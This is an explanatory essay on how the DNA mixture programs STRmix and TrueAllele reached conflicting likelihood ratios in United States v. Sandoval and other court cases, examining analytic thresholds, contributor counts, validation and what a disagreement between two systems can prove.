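The model of noise matters most when the peaks are low. A program that models background noise can use peaks that another laboratory would discard, but it can also treat noise as DNA. When one research group compared four variants of its own program, a single peak 6 relative fluorescence units (rfu) high caused one of the large differences between their results.

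Population data matter because a match with a rare genotype is stronger evidence than a match with a common one. Laboratories often calculate the ratio separately for several reference populations.

Finally, laboratories must choose which number to report. Because the calculation is uncertain, programs can produce a range as well as a best estimate, and laboratories often report the lower end of the range. This is cautious when the ratio is above 1, because it understates the evidence against the suspect, but when the ratio is below 1, it gives the strongest support in the range for the claim that he did not contribute. Guidelines from SWGDAM, a United States working group on DNA methods, allow several ways of reporting. They also let laboratories invert a ratio below 1, so that 0.01 becomes 100 to 1 in favour of someone else having contributed.

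Despite all these choices, the two programs usually agree on whether a sample supports a person's presence. *A tale of two PG systems* (2024) compared them on 48 mock casework samples from two to four people. In about 91% of 152 comparisons, both programs supported the person's presence, neither did, or both were inconclusive. Programs can agree in this way without producing similar numbers, and in the California case the numbers were not close.

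### The drug bag

In March 2016, police in Southern California stopped a driver and said that two plastic bags, holding about 80 grams of methamphetamine, had slipped from under his armpits. His lawyers suggested that the drugs belonged to someone else and asked for DNA tests on the bags. Peter Andrey Smith described the case, *United States v. Sandoval*, in *Undark* magazine in 2024. He reported that the main contributor to the DNA mixture on one bag appeared to be female. If there were only two contributors, the other had left 6.9 picograms, about one cell's worth. Analysts judged the sample unsuitable for comparison by eye, so they turned to software.

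STRmix gave odds of 24 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed to the sample. Cybergenetics also ran TrueAllele at the defence's request, and it gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million to 1 for the same hypothesis, depending on the reference population. Both programs favoured the same hypothesis, but their ratios differed by a factor of at least 50,000.

That difference could have mattered to a jury. Suppose the police account had persuaded a juror that the odds were 100 to 1 in favor of the defendant's DNA being on the bag. STRmix's figure would reduce those odds to about 4 to 1, so the juror would still think it likely. TrueAllele's lower figure would reduce them to about 1 to 12,000.

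Both results hurt the prosecution, which asked for a *Daubert* hearing to keep them out. Kalafut and colleagues write in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* that they know of no earlier case in which prosecutors tried to suppress evidence from probabilistic genotyping. The prosecutors had retained William Thompson, a professor emeritus of criminology and law, as a consultant, and they also asked for a new STRmix run with a lower threshold or none. The journalist Michael Dean Thompson reports in *A Black Box, a Guilty Plea, and an Uncertain Truth* that the analysts refused.

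The judge never ruled on the evidence after the hearing, and the case never went to trial. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024), in their *Commentary on* Thompson's article, write that the DNA evidence led the prosecutor to drop the more serious possession charge and offer a plea agreement, which the court accepted in March 2023. Smith dates the guilty plea to July 2023 and reports a sentence of 90 days in prison plus probation. Perlin created TrueAllele, so he has an interest in crediting the DNA evidence with the outcome, and the prosecutor may have had other reasons for the offer.

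Even knowing for certain that none of the DNA was the defendant's would not have settled whether the defendant had carried the drugs. Kalafut and colleagues think the DNA could show little about what anyone did with the bag, because they have doubts about how it was stored and handled.

### How much the threshold explains

In his 2023 account of the case, Thompson examined the results locus by locus. He traced the gap to differences in thresholds, modelling methods and settings, and estimates of how much DNA each person had contributed, and to what he called an "ad hoc" rule that TrueAllele used to set the ratio at some loci. He gave these as examples of the contestable assumptions behind such results.

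The people behind the two programs preferred the simpler explanation that the programs had received different data. The laboratory's threshold for STRmix was 40 rfu, which left 24 peaks at 14 of the 21 loci. TrueAllele used the ten highest peaks at every locus, 210 in all. Perlin and his co-authors point out that STRmix averaged only 1.7 peaks per locus at those 14 loci, when a two-person mixture needs three or four to be informative.

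The count exaggerates the difference, though. Two people can have at most four alleles at a locus, or 84 across all 21 loci, so at least 126 of TrueAllele's 210 peaks must have been noise or artefacts. A program that models noise can extract some information from these peaks, but the higher count does not mean that TrueAllele had nearly nine times as much DNA to work with.

A better test is to give STRmix more of the data and see what happens. Cybergenetics did this, and Allan and colleagues printed the results on their poster as logarithms. Converted into ordinary ratios, they include:

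| Threshold (rfu) | Peaks used | STRmix best estimate | Lower end of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11 | 1/3.35 | 1/12 |
| 60 | 16 | 1/4.9 | 1/9.4 |
| 50 | 21 | 1/11 | 1/22 |
| 40 | 24 | 1/14 | 1/24 |
| 30 | 29 | 1/740 | 1/2,400 |
| 20 | 38 | 1/30.5 million | 1/7.3 trillion |
| 10 | 54 | 1/4.8 million | 1/2.2 trillion |
| 0 | 210 | 0 | not given |

At high thresholds, the program's results support only weak conclusions. If a defendant's allele is missing from the chart at 40 rfu, it may have produced a peak of 35 that the laboratory ignored. At 10 rfu, that peak would be counted, so a missing allele is stronger evidence that his DNA is not in the sample. Lower thresholds also bring in peaks from other people's DNA.

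Kalafut and colleagues did their own rerun at 25 rfu, which added 11 alleles to the profile. Four matched the defendant and seven did not. STRmix then returned 8 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 125,000. They give the TrueAllele figure as 6 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 1.7 million. The rerun reduced the gap between the two programs from a factor of at least 50,000 to about 13. Most of the evidence against the defendant's presence came from two loci where peaks from a second person did not match him. The ratios at these loci were 0.022 and 0.031, which multiply to about 1 in 1,500.

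Kalafut and colleagues used generic program settings and one reference population, and they describe the rerun as an academic experiment rather than casework. Still, their answer falls between Cybergenetics' results for 20 and 30 rfu, which makes it more believable that both teams measured a real effect of the threshold. Neither team could say that TrueAllele or the lower threshold had given the right answer. Kalafut and colleagues stress that a lower threshold may have let in real DNA or more artefacts, and that the ratio can't be used to tell which.

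The reruns also show that the prosecution's request would have helped the defence. According to Kalafut and colleagues, Thompson had suggested a lower threshold because he could see faint peaks that lined up with the defendant's alleles. Some of the faint peaks did, but more did not, so the new run would have made STRmix's evidence for the defence thousands of times stronger.

### What the threshold leaves unexplained

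Perlin and his co-authors conclude that the difference in data explains the difference in results. They are mostly right about the size of the gap, but their table shows that the programs agreed less consistently than this conclusion suggests. At 10 rfu, STRmix's result was within a factor of four of TrueAllele's 1 in 1.2 million. At 20 rfu, with fewer peaks, it was about 25 times stronger than TrueAllele's. At 0 rfu, where STRmix received 210 peaks, as TrueAllele did, it returned a ratio of zero, which would mean that the defendant could not have contributed.

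The letter calls 1 in 30.5 million the strongest ratio in the study and leaves out the zero. The zero is probably better evidence about STRmix than about the defendant, since the laboratory had not validated the program to treat every small fluctuation in the baseline as possible DNA. But with the zero included, the programs came closest when STRmix had roughly a quarter as many peaks as TrueAllele and disagreed completely when the counts were equal, so more data did not steadily bring their results together.

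TrueAllele's own runs also varied. The poster lists three runs, each comparing the defendant with both contributors TrueAllele had inferred. The six ratios range from about 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 4 billion. Some of that spread comes from using two different contributors, so it doesn't measure only the program's repeatability. Cybergenetics compared STRmix's result at 10 rfu with the average of the six logarithms, which is equivalent to a ratio of about 1 in 2 million.

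The programs also estimated the contributors' shares of the mixture differently. STRmix put one contributor's share at 19% at the 40 rfu threshold and 8% at 10 rfu. TrueAllele's estimates for the two contributors were much closer to half each, with very wide uncertainty. If the sample held 92 picograms, as Michael Dean Thompson reports, then the 6.9 picograms of male DNA were about 7.5% of the total, which is closer to STRmix's estimates. Perlin and his co-authors reply that William Thompson looked at only a few loci with short DNA fragments, which degrade less, and that STRmix had too few peaks to estimate the shares at all. Their model lets each person's DNA degrade at a different rate, so it might reasonably estimate a larger overall share for a contributor who looks minor at the short loci. It's hard to tell whether its estimate was correct without knowing who left the DNA.

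The two sides' arguments about the ad hoc rule partly address different questions. The rule sets a floor under the ratio at a locus. Some limit is useful because the ratios multiply, so one allele lost to drop-out could otherwise wipe out the evidence from every other locus. Perlin and his co-authors answer that the floor came from a validation study of how lost alleles affect the ratio, which they presented in 2013. They add that two genotypes to which Thompson thought TrueAllele had given zero probability had received about 0.0002 each. Their reply answers the suggestion that the company had picked a convenient number. But even a floor based on a careful study can limit what the model would otherwise report, and a different floor could give a different total.

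Both camps noticed a technical flaw in Thompson's locus-by-locus comparison. He treated STRmix's weights and TrueAllele's as if they measured the same thing. STRmix's weight is the probability of the peaks given a genotype, while TrueAllele's is the probability of a genotype given the peaks. One can convert between them, but the raw numbers aren't comparable. Kalafut and colleagues nonetheless praised him for checking each locus against what he would have expected, which they consider vital to an expert's work.

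### Two contributors or three

The analyst had assumed two contributors because he saw no evidence of a third. Thompson thought the analyst would have been wise to try three as well, to see whether the result changed.

At 25 rfu, Kalafut and colleagues got 8 × 10⁻⁶ assuming two contributors and 0.05 assuming three. Adding the third contributor changed the strength of the evidence by a factor of about 6,000. At 10 rfu, they got 0.25 assuming three contributors, while Cybergenetics had got 1 in 4.8 million assuming two. Different teams did these two runs, so their other settings may not match, but the gap is as large as the original one between the two programs.

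Kalafut and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to Thompson's. They had obtained the raw data to look for a third person at 10 rfu and found no sign of one. They argue that adding a third person to the analysis anyway only weakens true evidence of exclusion and makes false evidence of inclusion more likely. Doing so after seeing an unwelcome result looks like an attempt to get a better number.

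They suggest averaging over the possible numbers of contributors instead. In the method they take from Slooten and Caliebe, each ratio counts in proportion to how probable that number of contributors is, given the profile and assuming that the defendant was not among them:

LR = LR₂ × Pr(2 contributors) + LR₃ × Pr(3 contributors)

They expect the average to be near the two-person figure of 8 × 10⁻⁶ because they think two contributors much more probable than three. But the three-person ratio is so much larger that it dominates the average unless a third contributor is extremely improbable. If the probability of three were only 1%, the average would be about 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, about 60 times weaker than the two-person figure. STRmix's own function for an uncertain number of contributors returned 6 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 17,000. All of these figures still favour the defendant, as Kalafut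 and colleagues emphasise, but they would not all have the same effect on a juror who started out fairly sure of his guilt.

### Why STRmix's result is both 1/24 and 0.11

Accounts of the case differ on the original STRmix result. Thompson gives 24 to 1 for exclusion, a ratio of about 0.04. Kalafut and colleagues mention a ratio "reported in the case" of 0.11, or about 1 in 9, and Cybergenetics' *Response to Thompson article in the Journal of Forensic Sciences* (2023) puts it at around one in ten.

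The 24 is almost certainly the lower end of STRmix's range. Kalafut and colleagues write that the analyst's report gave only the lower bound, and Cybergenetics' rerun at 40 rfu has a lower bound of 1/24. The 0.11 is probably a best estimate. Its reciprocal, about 9, lies inside the range of 5 to 24 that Smith gives for STRmix. It is also close to the best estimates in the Cybergenetics rerun, which were 1/14 for whether the defendant contributed at all and 1/7 for whether he was a particular one of the two contributors. But 0.11 does not appear in that rerun, and if the analyst's report gave only the lower bound, it is unclear where in the case 0.11 was reported.

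Thompson objected to the choice of bound. Laboratories report the lower bound to be cautious, but here it gave the plausible value most favourable to the defendant. He has a good point, and Kalafut and colleagues do not really dispute it. They reply that STRmix did not show the upper bound to its users, that both bounds were available to the court, and that they knew of no standards body that had discussed which bound to report for a ratio below 1. They would rather report the best estimate.

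The best estimate and the lower bound differ by less than a factor of two at 40 rfu, but by a factor of about 240,000 at 20 rfu. Kalafut and colleagues acknowledge that STRmix is imprecise for ratios below 1. Allan and colleagues wrote that STRmix's results spanned 12 orders of magnitude, which is true of the lower bounds, but the best estimates above zero spanned only seven.

### Whether laboratories should repeat the analysis

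Thompson recommended that analysts who use STRmix on very small samples repeat the calculation at several thresholds and disclose any large differences. He meant this as a test of robustness and agreed that it would be unethical to adjust a threshold to get a desired result.

Kalafut and colleagues object that a laboratory sets its threshold when it validates its instruments, long before an analyst sees the case, and that standard procedures rightly prevent her from changing it out of curiosity. Trying two thresholds and two numbers of contributors would produce four likelihood ratios, each with a best estimate and two bounds, so the analyst would have 12 numbers and no way to know which was best. Kalafut and colleagues add that Thompson once criticised forensic analysts for changing the criteria for a match after seeing the suspect's profile.

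In later correspondence, Thompson argued that the reruns had vindicated him, since lowering the threshold had helped to explain why the programs disagreed. Kalafut and colleagues partly agreed, if the aim was to test the programs, but said that an analyst's aim is to produce a number she can justify in court. These aims are easier to combine than Kalafut and colleagues suggest, because an analyst can recommend the figure from her validated procedure and also explain that it would change by a factor of thousands if she counted slightly fainter peaks. Without that explanation, a court told only "24 to 1" would not know how much the figure depends on the threshold.

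### Who has a stake in which program

Perlin is the chief executive and owner of Cybergenetics, and his co-authors on the poster work there. Nasir Butt, one of his two co-authors on the published letter, works for a county medical examiner and had earlier worked with him to validate TrueAllele. John Buckleton, who signed the letter with Kalafut, is a developer of STRmix and works for the New Zealand institute behind it. The two groups are competitors, but both benefit from the explanation that the programs received different data, because it leaves both programs looking sound. The reruns give that explanation a good deal of support, but because both groups had an interest in it, the data that fit it badly, such as the zero at 0 rfu, deserve more attention than either group gave them.

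Thompson sold no competing program, but he had worked for the side that wanted both results excluded. Cybergenetics wrote that he had prepared a partisan report that the prosecution then declined to use. Thompson (2023), in *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin*, denied that such a report had ever existed. He said he had reviewed the evidence and been available to answer the prosecutors' questions, but had not testified. In a later reply in the journal, which Smith quotes, he said he had wanted to understand how two programs could produce such different results.

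He declined to answer the company's longer critique point by point because he thought it mixed science with personal attacks. Cybergenetics replied that by staying silent he had conceded that the article had no scientific merit, and that he should retract it. His silence is poor evidence that he conceded this, particularly when the critique ran to 103 pages.

They also disagreed about testing. Thompson had repeated an account by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a White House advisory body, that Perlin told a 2016 meeting it was mathematically impossible for TrueAllele's approach to implicate someone wrongly. Perlin's company called this a fabrication and said he had argued for testing and handed over 34 validation studies. Buckleton, who was at the meeting, emailed Perlin that he remembered it as the council did. Buckleton is a competitor of Perlin's, though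 Thompson also recalled hearing Perlin make similar claims elsewhere.

Thompson and the STRmix developers agree that validation is how to find out whether a lower threshold makes a program more accurate. The reruns could not show whether it does, because nobody knows who left the DNA on the bag. Cybergenetics has since moved further from the position Thompson and the developers share, announcing a 2026 paper with the claims that TrueAllele can always report a result and that laboratories can validate such software without samples for which they know the correct answer.

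## Court rulings in which one DNA program was set against another

The judge in the California drug case never ruled on the DNA evidence, so he did not have to address the difference between the STRmix and TrueAllele results. Judges in New York and Washington, D.C., did rule in cases where the two programs produced different results for the same sample. A Wisconsin judge excluded STRmix and objected that nobody had compared it enough with other programs.

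### *People v. Hillary*

In October 2011, someone strangled 12-year-old Garrett Phillips at his home in Potsdam, New York. Police suspected Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had dated the boy's mother and lived briefly with the family. According to the ruling in *The People of the State of New York v. Oral Nicholas Hillary* (Catena, 2016), the state police laboratory excluded Hillary from every sample it could compare with his profile except a mixture from the fingernails of the boy's left hand. Its analysts could neither include nor exclude him as a contributor to that mixture.

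Starting in 2013, the laboratory had Cybergenetics run TrueAllele on the fingernail data, with results that Catena called inconclusive. A grand jury still indicted Hillary in 2014. After TrueAllele failed to help its case, the prosecution turned to a second program, STRmix. In November 2015 William Fitzpatrick, a district attorney assisting the prosecution, emailed John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, to say that part of the mixture appeared consistent with Hillary and to ask for a statistical weight.

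STRmix gave the prosecution a strong result. The company's own account, *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*, reports a best estimate of 526,000 and a lower bound of 335,000, which is probably the source of the round figure of 300,000. The sample contained about 100 times as much DNA from the boy as from the other person. In three tests at a threshold of 50 rfu, 11 alleles matched Hillary and none was unexplained.

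That account describes the match as 11 matching alleles and no mismatches. This is true of the alleles the laboratory detected, but Buckleton testified that Hillary also has several alleles that did not appear in the profile. The test kit covers 15 loci, so one person can have up to 30 alleles. Drop-out could easily explain the missing alleles in so faint a sample, but then the strength of the match depends on how the program models drop-out.

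Accounts of TrueAllele's result vary more. Cybergenetics' *STRmix precluded as inadmissible DNA evidence in Hillary case* (2016) claims that the program showed Hillary "was not connected" to the DNA evidence. Perlin had been more cautious in an email of October 2014, which Kalafut and colleagues quote in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*. He wrote that some loci suggested a match but that the others outweighed them. The combined ratio was near 1 in the best runs and clearly below 1 in most. He added that Hillary might have contributed 1% to 5% of the DNA, but that the analysis did not support this statistically. The email is probably the best guide to TrueAllele's result, because Perlin wrote it a year before anyone asked for a STRmix run.

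The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology cited a newspaper article for the two programs' results, but Kalafut and colleagues found that the article contains neither result. The programs did disagree, however. One program's ratio was in the hundreds of thousands, while the other's was usually below 1.

Perlin blamed the threshold, as he later did in the California case. In a document that the defence filed two days before the ruling, he argued that STRmix would have excluded Hillary at 30 rfu, because the faint peaks between 30 and 50 rfu suggested that the DNA was not his. Cybergenetics' announcement gives no ratio for a run at that threshold. To exclude Hillary, the ratio would have to fall from 526,000 to below 1. By comparison, lowering the threshold from 40 to 30 rfu in the California reruns changed STRmix's best estimate by a factor of about 50.

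Catena did not need to settle that argument. On 26 August 2016 he found that STRmix met the *Frye* test because the relevant scientists generally accepted it. He added that doubts about how it handles a very small amount of one person's DNA in a mixture dominated by another's affected only the weight of the evidence. But New York law also required the prosecution to show that the experts had applied the accepted method properly to this sample. The prosecution failed to show this because the state police laboratory had never validated STRmix on its own samples.

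Without validation in the laboratory, Buckleton had to assemble the six laboratory-specific settings that STRmix needs from several sources. He set one of them, the drop-in rate, to zero, and Catena noted that a higher rate would have helped Hillary. Buckleton testified that validation in the laboratory was best practice and that he had done the "next best" thing, relying on the program to tolerate small inaccuracies. Catena also excluded a simpler match statistic of 39 million, because Buckleton himself had said it was unfair to Hillary.

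TrueAllele's result appears in the ruling only as background. Catena excluded STRmix because of the missing validation, and that reason would have applied even if TrueAllele had agreed with STRmix or had never been run. The prosecution asked him to reconsider, but he refused on 8 September for the same reason. Hillary had chosen a trial without a jury, and Catena acquitted him on 28 September.

### *Wisconsin v. Williams*

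In 2022 Judge Carolina Stark refused to admit STRmix in the prosecution of Troy Darnel Williams. Buckleton, Susik and colleagues (2023) report in *A diagnosis of the primary difference between EuroForMix and STRmix* that she criticised the lack of comparisons between programs to test their reliability. By their account, she objected to the general evidence for STRmix, so *Williams* does not show that a rival program's different result in a particular case is enough to exclude a program.

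Stark had some scientific support. In a 2021 draft review, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory, argued that comparing likelihood ratios from several systems would help courts judge reliability, since there is no true ratio to check them against. It also warned against assuming that differences between experts' ratios would be too small to affect the outcome of a case.

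Buckleton and colleagues agree that a large difference casts doubt on at least one program, but object that it does not reveal which one. In one of their examples, researchers made a mixture from four people's DNA and invented a fifth profile by combining alleles from the real donors. When analysts assumed three contributors, EuroForMix gave a ratio of more than a million in favour of the invented person's presence, while STRmix gave about 1 in 1.7 billion. The researchers could tell that EuroForMix was wrong only because they knew who was in the mixture, and a court would need similar information. Buckleton and two of his co-authors developed STRmix, so they had a reason to choose an example that favours it, but their objection would still apply if the results were reversed.

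Comparisons like these would therefore be most useful to a judge like Stark if they used samples with known contributors. She could then see how often the programs disagree and which one tends to be right when they do. Requiring a comparison without known contributors would be a weaker safeguard, because a program could pass by agreeing with another that makes the same mistakes.

In 2023, German forensic experts responded to disagreement between programs by recommending that laboratories call any ratio below a million inconclusive. Four programs had given ratios for the same samples that differed by four orders of magnitude. Under the recommendation, STRmix's ratio of 526,000 in *Hillary* would have been inconclusive. Buckleton and colleagues worry that such cut-offs hurt innocent people, since a laboratory that treats every low ratio as inconclusive will also fail to report evidence that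 someone did not contribute DNA to the sample.

Stark's ruling does not bind other courts, and it seems to have had little influence. Three years later, a judge in New Jersey admitted STRmix in a much longer decision and cited more than a dozen rulings on DNA software from other courts, but not Stark's.

### The gun and magazine in *Mills*

In *United States v. Mills*, the defendant used TrueAllele against the government. Prosecutors charged Ravel Mills with a murder committed in Washington, D.C., in April 2020. Investigators recovered a gun about a month later, and ballistics evidence linked it to the killing. According to *Declaration of Mark W. Perlin (US v. Mills)*, an analyst at the city's laboratory ran STRmix on DNA from the gun and its magazine but could not interpret the minor contributors, the people who had left the least DNA. Bode Technology, a private laboratory, later reviewed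 the data by hand and excluded Mills as a major contributor, but it could not interpret the minor contributors either.

Mills's public defenders then asked Cybergenetics to examine the same data. TrueAllele excluded him from every part of both mixtures. Its ratio for the minor contributor was 1 in 72.8 million on the gun and 1 in 161 billion on the magazine. STRmix had produced no result for the minor contributors, so the two programs did not contradict each other. Without TrueAllele's result, however, the government could still have told the jury that Mills's DNA might be on the gun.

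In June 2023 the government asked the court to exclude TrueAllele's results for the minor contributors, citing Perlin's own 2015 validation study. The government read the study as showing that TrueAllele wrongly excluded people who had contributed less than 10% of the DNA between 18% and 60% of the time. According to the order in *United States of America v. Ravel Mills* (Superior Court of the District of Columbia, 2023), Mills did not dispute that such a high error rate would make a method inadmissible. He relied on a declaration in which Perlin explained that the study had used an older way of calculating ratios.

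Judge Anthony Epstein admitted the evidence on 3 August without holding a hearing. He ruled that the government's objections concerned the weight of the evidence, so the government could raise them in cross-examination and present its own evidence about TrueAllele. The government had not replied to Perlin's declaration, so Epstein said he had no basis to question it.

However, one of Epstein's figures does not match the declaration. He wrote that the current version's error rate was between 0% and 5% for people who had contributed 1% to 10% of the DNA. Perlin had recalculated the rates from the 2015 study as follows:

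| Share of the DNA | True contributors tested | Wrongly excluded | Comparable contributor in *Mills* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | 20 | 7 (35%) | Magazine, 2.4% |
| 5–10% | 17 | 0 | Gun, 5.9% |

The 35% rate applies to the magazine and is within the range that Mills had accepted would be disqualifying. The government could have pointed this out in a reply. The zero rate for the gun is encouraging, but 17 tests are too few to show that errors are rare. A program that wrongly excluded 16% of such people would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 17 tests.

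Perlin had a further argument, which is that these rates count every ratio below 1 as an exclusion, however weak. The most extreme of the seven wrong exclusions was 1 in 3,126, nowhere near the ratios for the gun or magazine. He also relied on a mathematical limit. If H₁ is the hypothesis that the person contributed and H₂ the hypothesis that he did not, any result with a ratio of x or less is at most x times as probable under H₁ as under H₂. Adding up all such results gives:

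Pr(LR ≤ x | H₁) ≤ x × Pr(LR ≤ x | H₂) ≤ x

A true contributor should get a ratio of 1 in a million or lower no more than once in a million times. Cybergenetics also calculated a more precise error rate for each result. For the magazine, it was 1 in 343 trillion.

This reasoning is sound if the program's probabilities are accurate, but the declaration gives reason to doubt them when someone has left very little DNA. Perlin listed the calculated error rate for each of the seven wrong exclusions. The lowest was 1 in 1.21 million, and an error that rare should occur in only about one in 60,000 sets of 20 independent tests. The other six rates ranged from 1 in 234 to about 1 in 23,000, yet all seven errors occurred in the same 20 tests. The calculated rates were evidently far too low for these samples.

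TrueAllele may still have been right about the magazine. Its ratio there was about 50 million times more extreme than the worst error in the study, and Perlin cited two other validation studies that found no false exclusions in two- and three-person mixtures. But the figure of 1 in 343 trillion, which Epstein repeated in his order, comes from the program's own model, not from a count of its errors.

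Perlin also declared that, to his knowledge, no government had challenged a defendant's use of TrueAllele before. That seems to conflict with the California case, where prosecutors had asked for a *Daubert* hearing to exclude DNA results, including TrueAllele's. He may have thought they were really challenging STRmix.

A jury convicted Mills of second-degree murder that October. *Jury Finds District Man Guilty of Second-Degree Murder in 2020 Shooting* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, 2023) credits video, circumstantial evidence and evidence of motive, and doesn't mention DNA. The verdict is weak evidence of how the jurors would have viewed TrueAllele's result, since they could have accepted that Mills's DNA was not on the gun and still believed he had fired it.

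### Recent rulings on a single program

Most challenges to DNA software do not involve a rival result. One example is *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, the decision that left out *Williams*. Lemieux (2025) admitted two versions of STRmix in this prosecution for four murders, after twelve days of testimony and argument. Seven experts testified for the state, including Buckleton, and five for the defence. The defence attacked the program's method and code, how two laboratories had set it up, and its use on the samples in the case.

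The defence's computer scientists had said that nobody could call STRmix reliable without a comprehensive review, but they had not carried one out. Lemieux was unimpressed that they had called the supporting documents lacking "and gone no further". One way to go further would have been to run another program on the samples. A conflicting result would have given the defence something specific to put to the state's experts, though Lemieux would still have had to decide whether STRmix was reliable in general.

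Courts have also continued to admit TrueAllele. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Admissibility* records that a Connecticut trial court admitted it in *State v. Karun* on 25 February 2026. The company links to written rulings for most of the cases it lists but not for *Karun*, so the entry gives the outcome without the judge's reasons. In New York, Gopee (2025) refused to hold a *Frye* hearing on STRmix in *The People of the State of New York v. Marvin Chartelain*.

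Defendants can still successfully challenge DNA evidence by using the laboratory's validation records. In *State of Minnesota v. Exavier Lloyd Porter* (King, 2025), an attempted murder case, the state laboratory said that DNA from a pistol came from five people, and it reported a STRmix ratio of more than 100 billion linking the defendant to that DNA. A defence expert, Cynthia Cale, compared the laboratory's validation studies with published guidelines and questioned whether the studies were sufficient to support an analysis of that mixture. The laboratory's technical leader replied that it had validated STRmix for up to five contributors.

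King found Cale credible and described some of the technical leader's testimony as misleading but not incorrect. She compared accreditation to restaurant hygiene rules, which apply to both a burger bar and an expensive steakhouse, so a customer can't use them to judge the quality of the food. Forensic Resources' *State v. Porter Memorandum and Order (MN 2025)* reports that she excluded the testimony about the five-person mixture. As in *Hillary*, the defence succeeded by questioning how well the laboratory had tested the program, and did not have to persuade the judge that another program's answer was right.

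### Whether any court chose between the programs

The judges in *Hillary*, *Williams* and *Mills* did not decide which program's answer was correct, partly because they were ruling only on admissibility. Epstein left the dispute over TrueAllele to the jury, and a jury does not normally give reasons for its verdict. If a judge excludes one of the programs, as Catena did, the conflict may never reach the jury.

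The courts also depended heavily on the programs' developers. Buckleton's frankness about the missing validation helped keep STRmix out of *Hillary*, and Perlin's declaration got TrueAllele admitted in *Mills*. The error rate in *Mills* was mistaken, which can happen when the other side does not check a developer's figures.

The closest to an exception is a more recent ruling in Massachusetts, in *Commonwealth v. Wright*, a case that dates back to 1984. Edward Wright was seeking a new trial, and Cybergenetics reports that in April 2025 the court found TrueAllele "reliable and credible". On its page about the case, Cybergenetics contrasts TrueAllele with another DNA program that used less of the data, and argues that the other program's ratio fell in a range where that program could not clearly separate a match from a non-match. But the judge overturned Wright's conviction after finding that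 the prosecution had deliberately withheld evidence of a break-in at the crime scene. The judge could also have preferred TrueAllele's result without thinking the other program was wrong, because a weak ratio can be the correct answer for a program that uses less data.

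## What a disagreement between two systems proves

Few judges have had to decide what a disagreement between two validated programs proves. Under premise 2, the disagreement is itself evidence that the challenged output is wrong. Some computer scientists defend a version of that view, but several forensic statisticians think a disagreement by itself shows almost nothing.

### Disagreement as a warning

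People who find a fault in ordinary software can complain or switch to a competitor, so its maker has a reason to fix it. In *When Trusted Black Boxes Don’t Agree*, Matthews, Northup and colleagues (2020) argue that this pressure is weak for DNA software, because laboratories choose it but defendants suffer from its mistakes. A defendant who complains that a program has wrongly linked him to a sample sounds just like a guilty one, so his complaint may go uninvestigated.

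The main example is the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner's office built and used from 2012 to 2017. FST's output was evidence in more than 1,000 serious criminal cases. The developers knew that FST sometimes returned impossible answers. They dropped the data that triggered the fault, told nobody when they did so in a particular case, and resisted outside review for five years. A second program run on the same samples might have exposed the fault without the developers' cooperation.

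Matthews and colleagues compared FST with two open-source programs, LRmix and EuroForMix. They used mixtures that the medical examiner's office had made to validate FST, so they knew whose DNA was in each one. They obtained about 1,200 ratios for true contributors and 336,000 for other people. Each program's average ratio supported the correct hypothesis for both groups, but the averages differed between programs. The F statistic, which compares the differences between programs with the scatter within each, was above 8,000 under the default settings and fell below 100 when the researchers matched the settings as closely as they could.

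This suggests settings caused much of the difference. The remaining difference was still statistically significant, but with so many results even a trivial one would be. Averages also don't show how often two programs gave opposite answers about the same person, which is what a challenger would most want to know.

In individual cases the gap can be much wider. In *People v. Robinson*, a post-conviction dispute, TrueAllele calculated that the DNA from a fingernail sample was trillions of times more probable if the defendant had not contributed to it than if he had. STRmix's figure for the same comparison was only 666, which the laboratory classed as uninformative, and a more complete profile of the victim raised it only to 1,980.

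Matthews and colleagues recommend regular comparisons of several programs on real casework. STRmix's makers announced in March 2025 that laboratories had used the program in more than 690,000 cases, according to *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026). Across that many cases, large conflicts would show developers where to look for faults, even if nobody knew at first which program was wrong. But someone deciding a single case has to decide what to believe before developers can investigate.

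### Berger's two forecasters

The analogy of the two weather forecasters applies to her problem. Kalafut and colleagues, who credit it to an email from Charles Berger, use it to express their frustration with studies that compare programs without testing which is right. In their view, a disagreement between the forecasters is uninformative until we know each one's record.

Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and we know one forecaster is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, but not which is which. If one forecasts rain, the chance of rain rises to 70%, because she is equally likely to be the better or the worse forecaster. If the other then forecasts dry weather, the chance of rain falls back to 50%.

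Berger is right that the conflict gives us no reason to expect a dry day, but it does give anyone who had been relying on the first forecast a good reason to stop. The same applies to a decision-maker who has already heard the challenged system's output. A conflict between systems of unknown quality can therefore impeach that output even when it doesn't support the opposite conclusion.

How much a conflict between two forecasters matters depends on their records. If a forecaster who is right 90% of the time predicts rain and one who is right 50% of the time predicts dry weather, the chance of rain stays at 90%, because the second forecast is no better than a coin toss. If both are right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their forecasts cancel out and the chance of rain is 50%.

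### How much a rival's "no" is worth

Most systems' records are more complicated than forecasters' records, because a system can be good at catching guilty people and bad at clearing innocent ones, or the reverse. Suppose 200 of an insurer's 1,000 claims are fraudulent. System A flags 90% of the fraudulent claims (180) and 5% of the honest ones (40), so a flagged claim has a 180 in 220 chance, or 82%, of being fraudulent.

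A claimant whom A has flagged then runs a rival, system B, which clears her. The effect depends on B's record:

| B flags this share of fraudulent claims | B flags this share of honest claims | Fraudulent claims flagged by A that B clears | Honest claims flagged by A that B clears | Chance of fraud after B's clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 72 | 38 | 65% |
| 95% | 5% | 9 | 38 | 19% |
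| 95% | 20% | 9 | 32 | 22% |

The same calculation in odds, for the first row, is:

posterior odds = (0.20 ÷ 0.80) × (0.90 ÷ 0.05) × (0.40 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 1.9

The last factor is the weight of B's "no". Its numerator is B's miss rate, the share of fraudulent claims that B fails to flag. Cutting the miss rate from 40% to 5% lowers the chance of fraud from 65% to 19%, while quadrupling the false alarm rate raises it only from 19% to 22%. A system that rarely flags honest claims can still be nearly useless for clearing someone if it misses many fraudulent ones.

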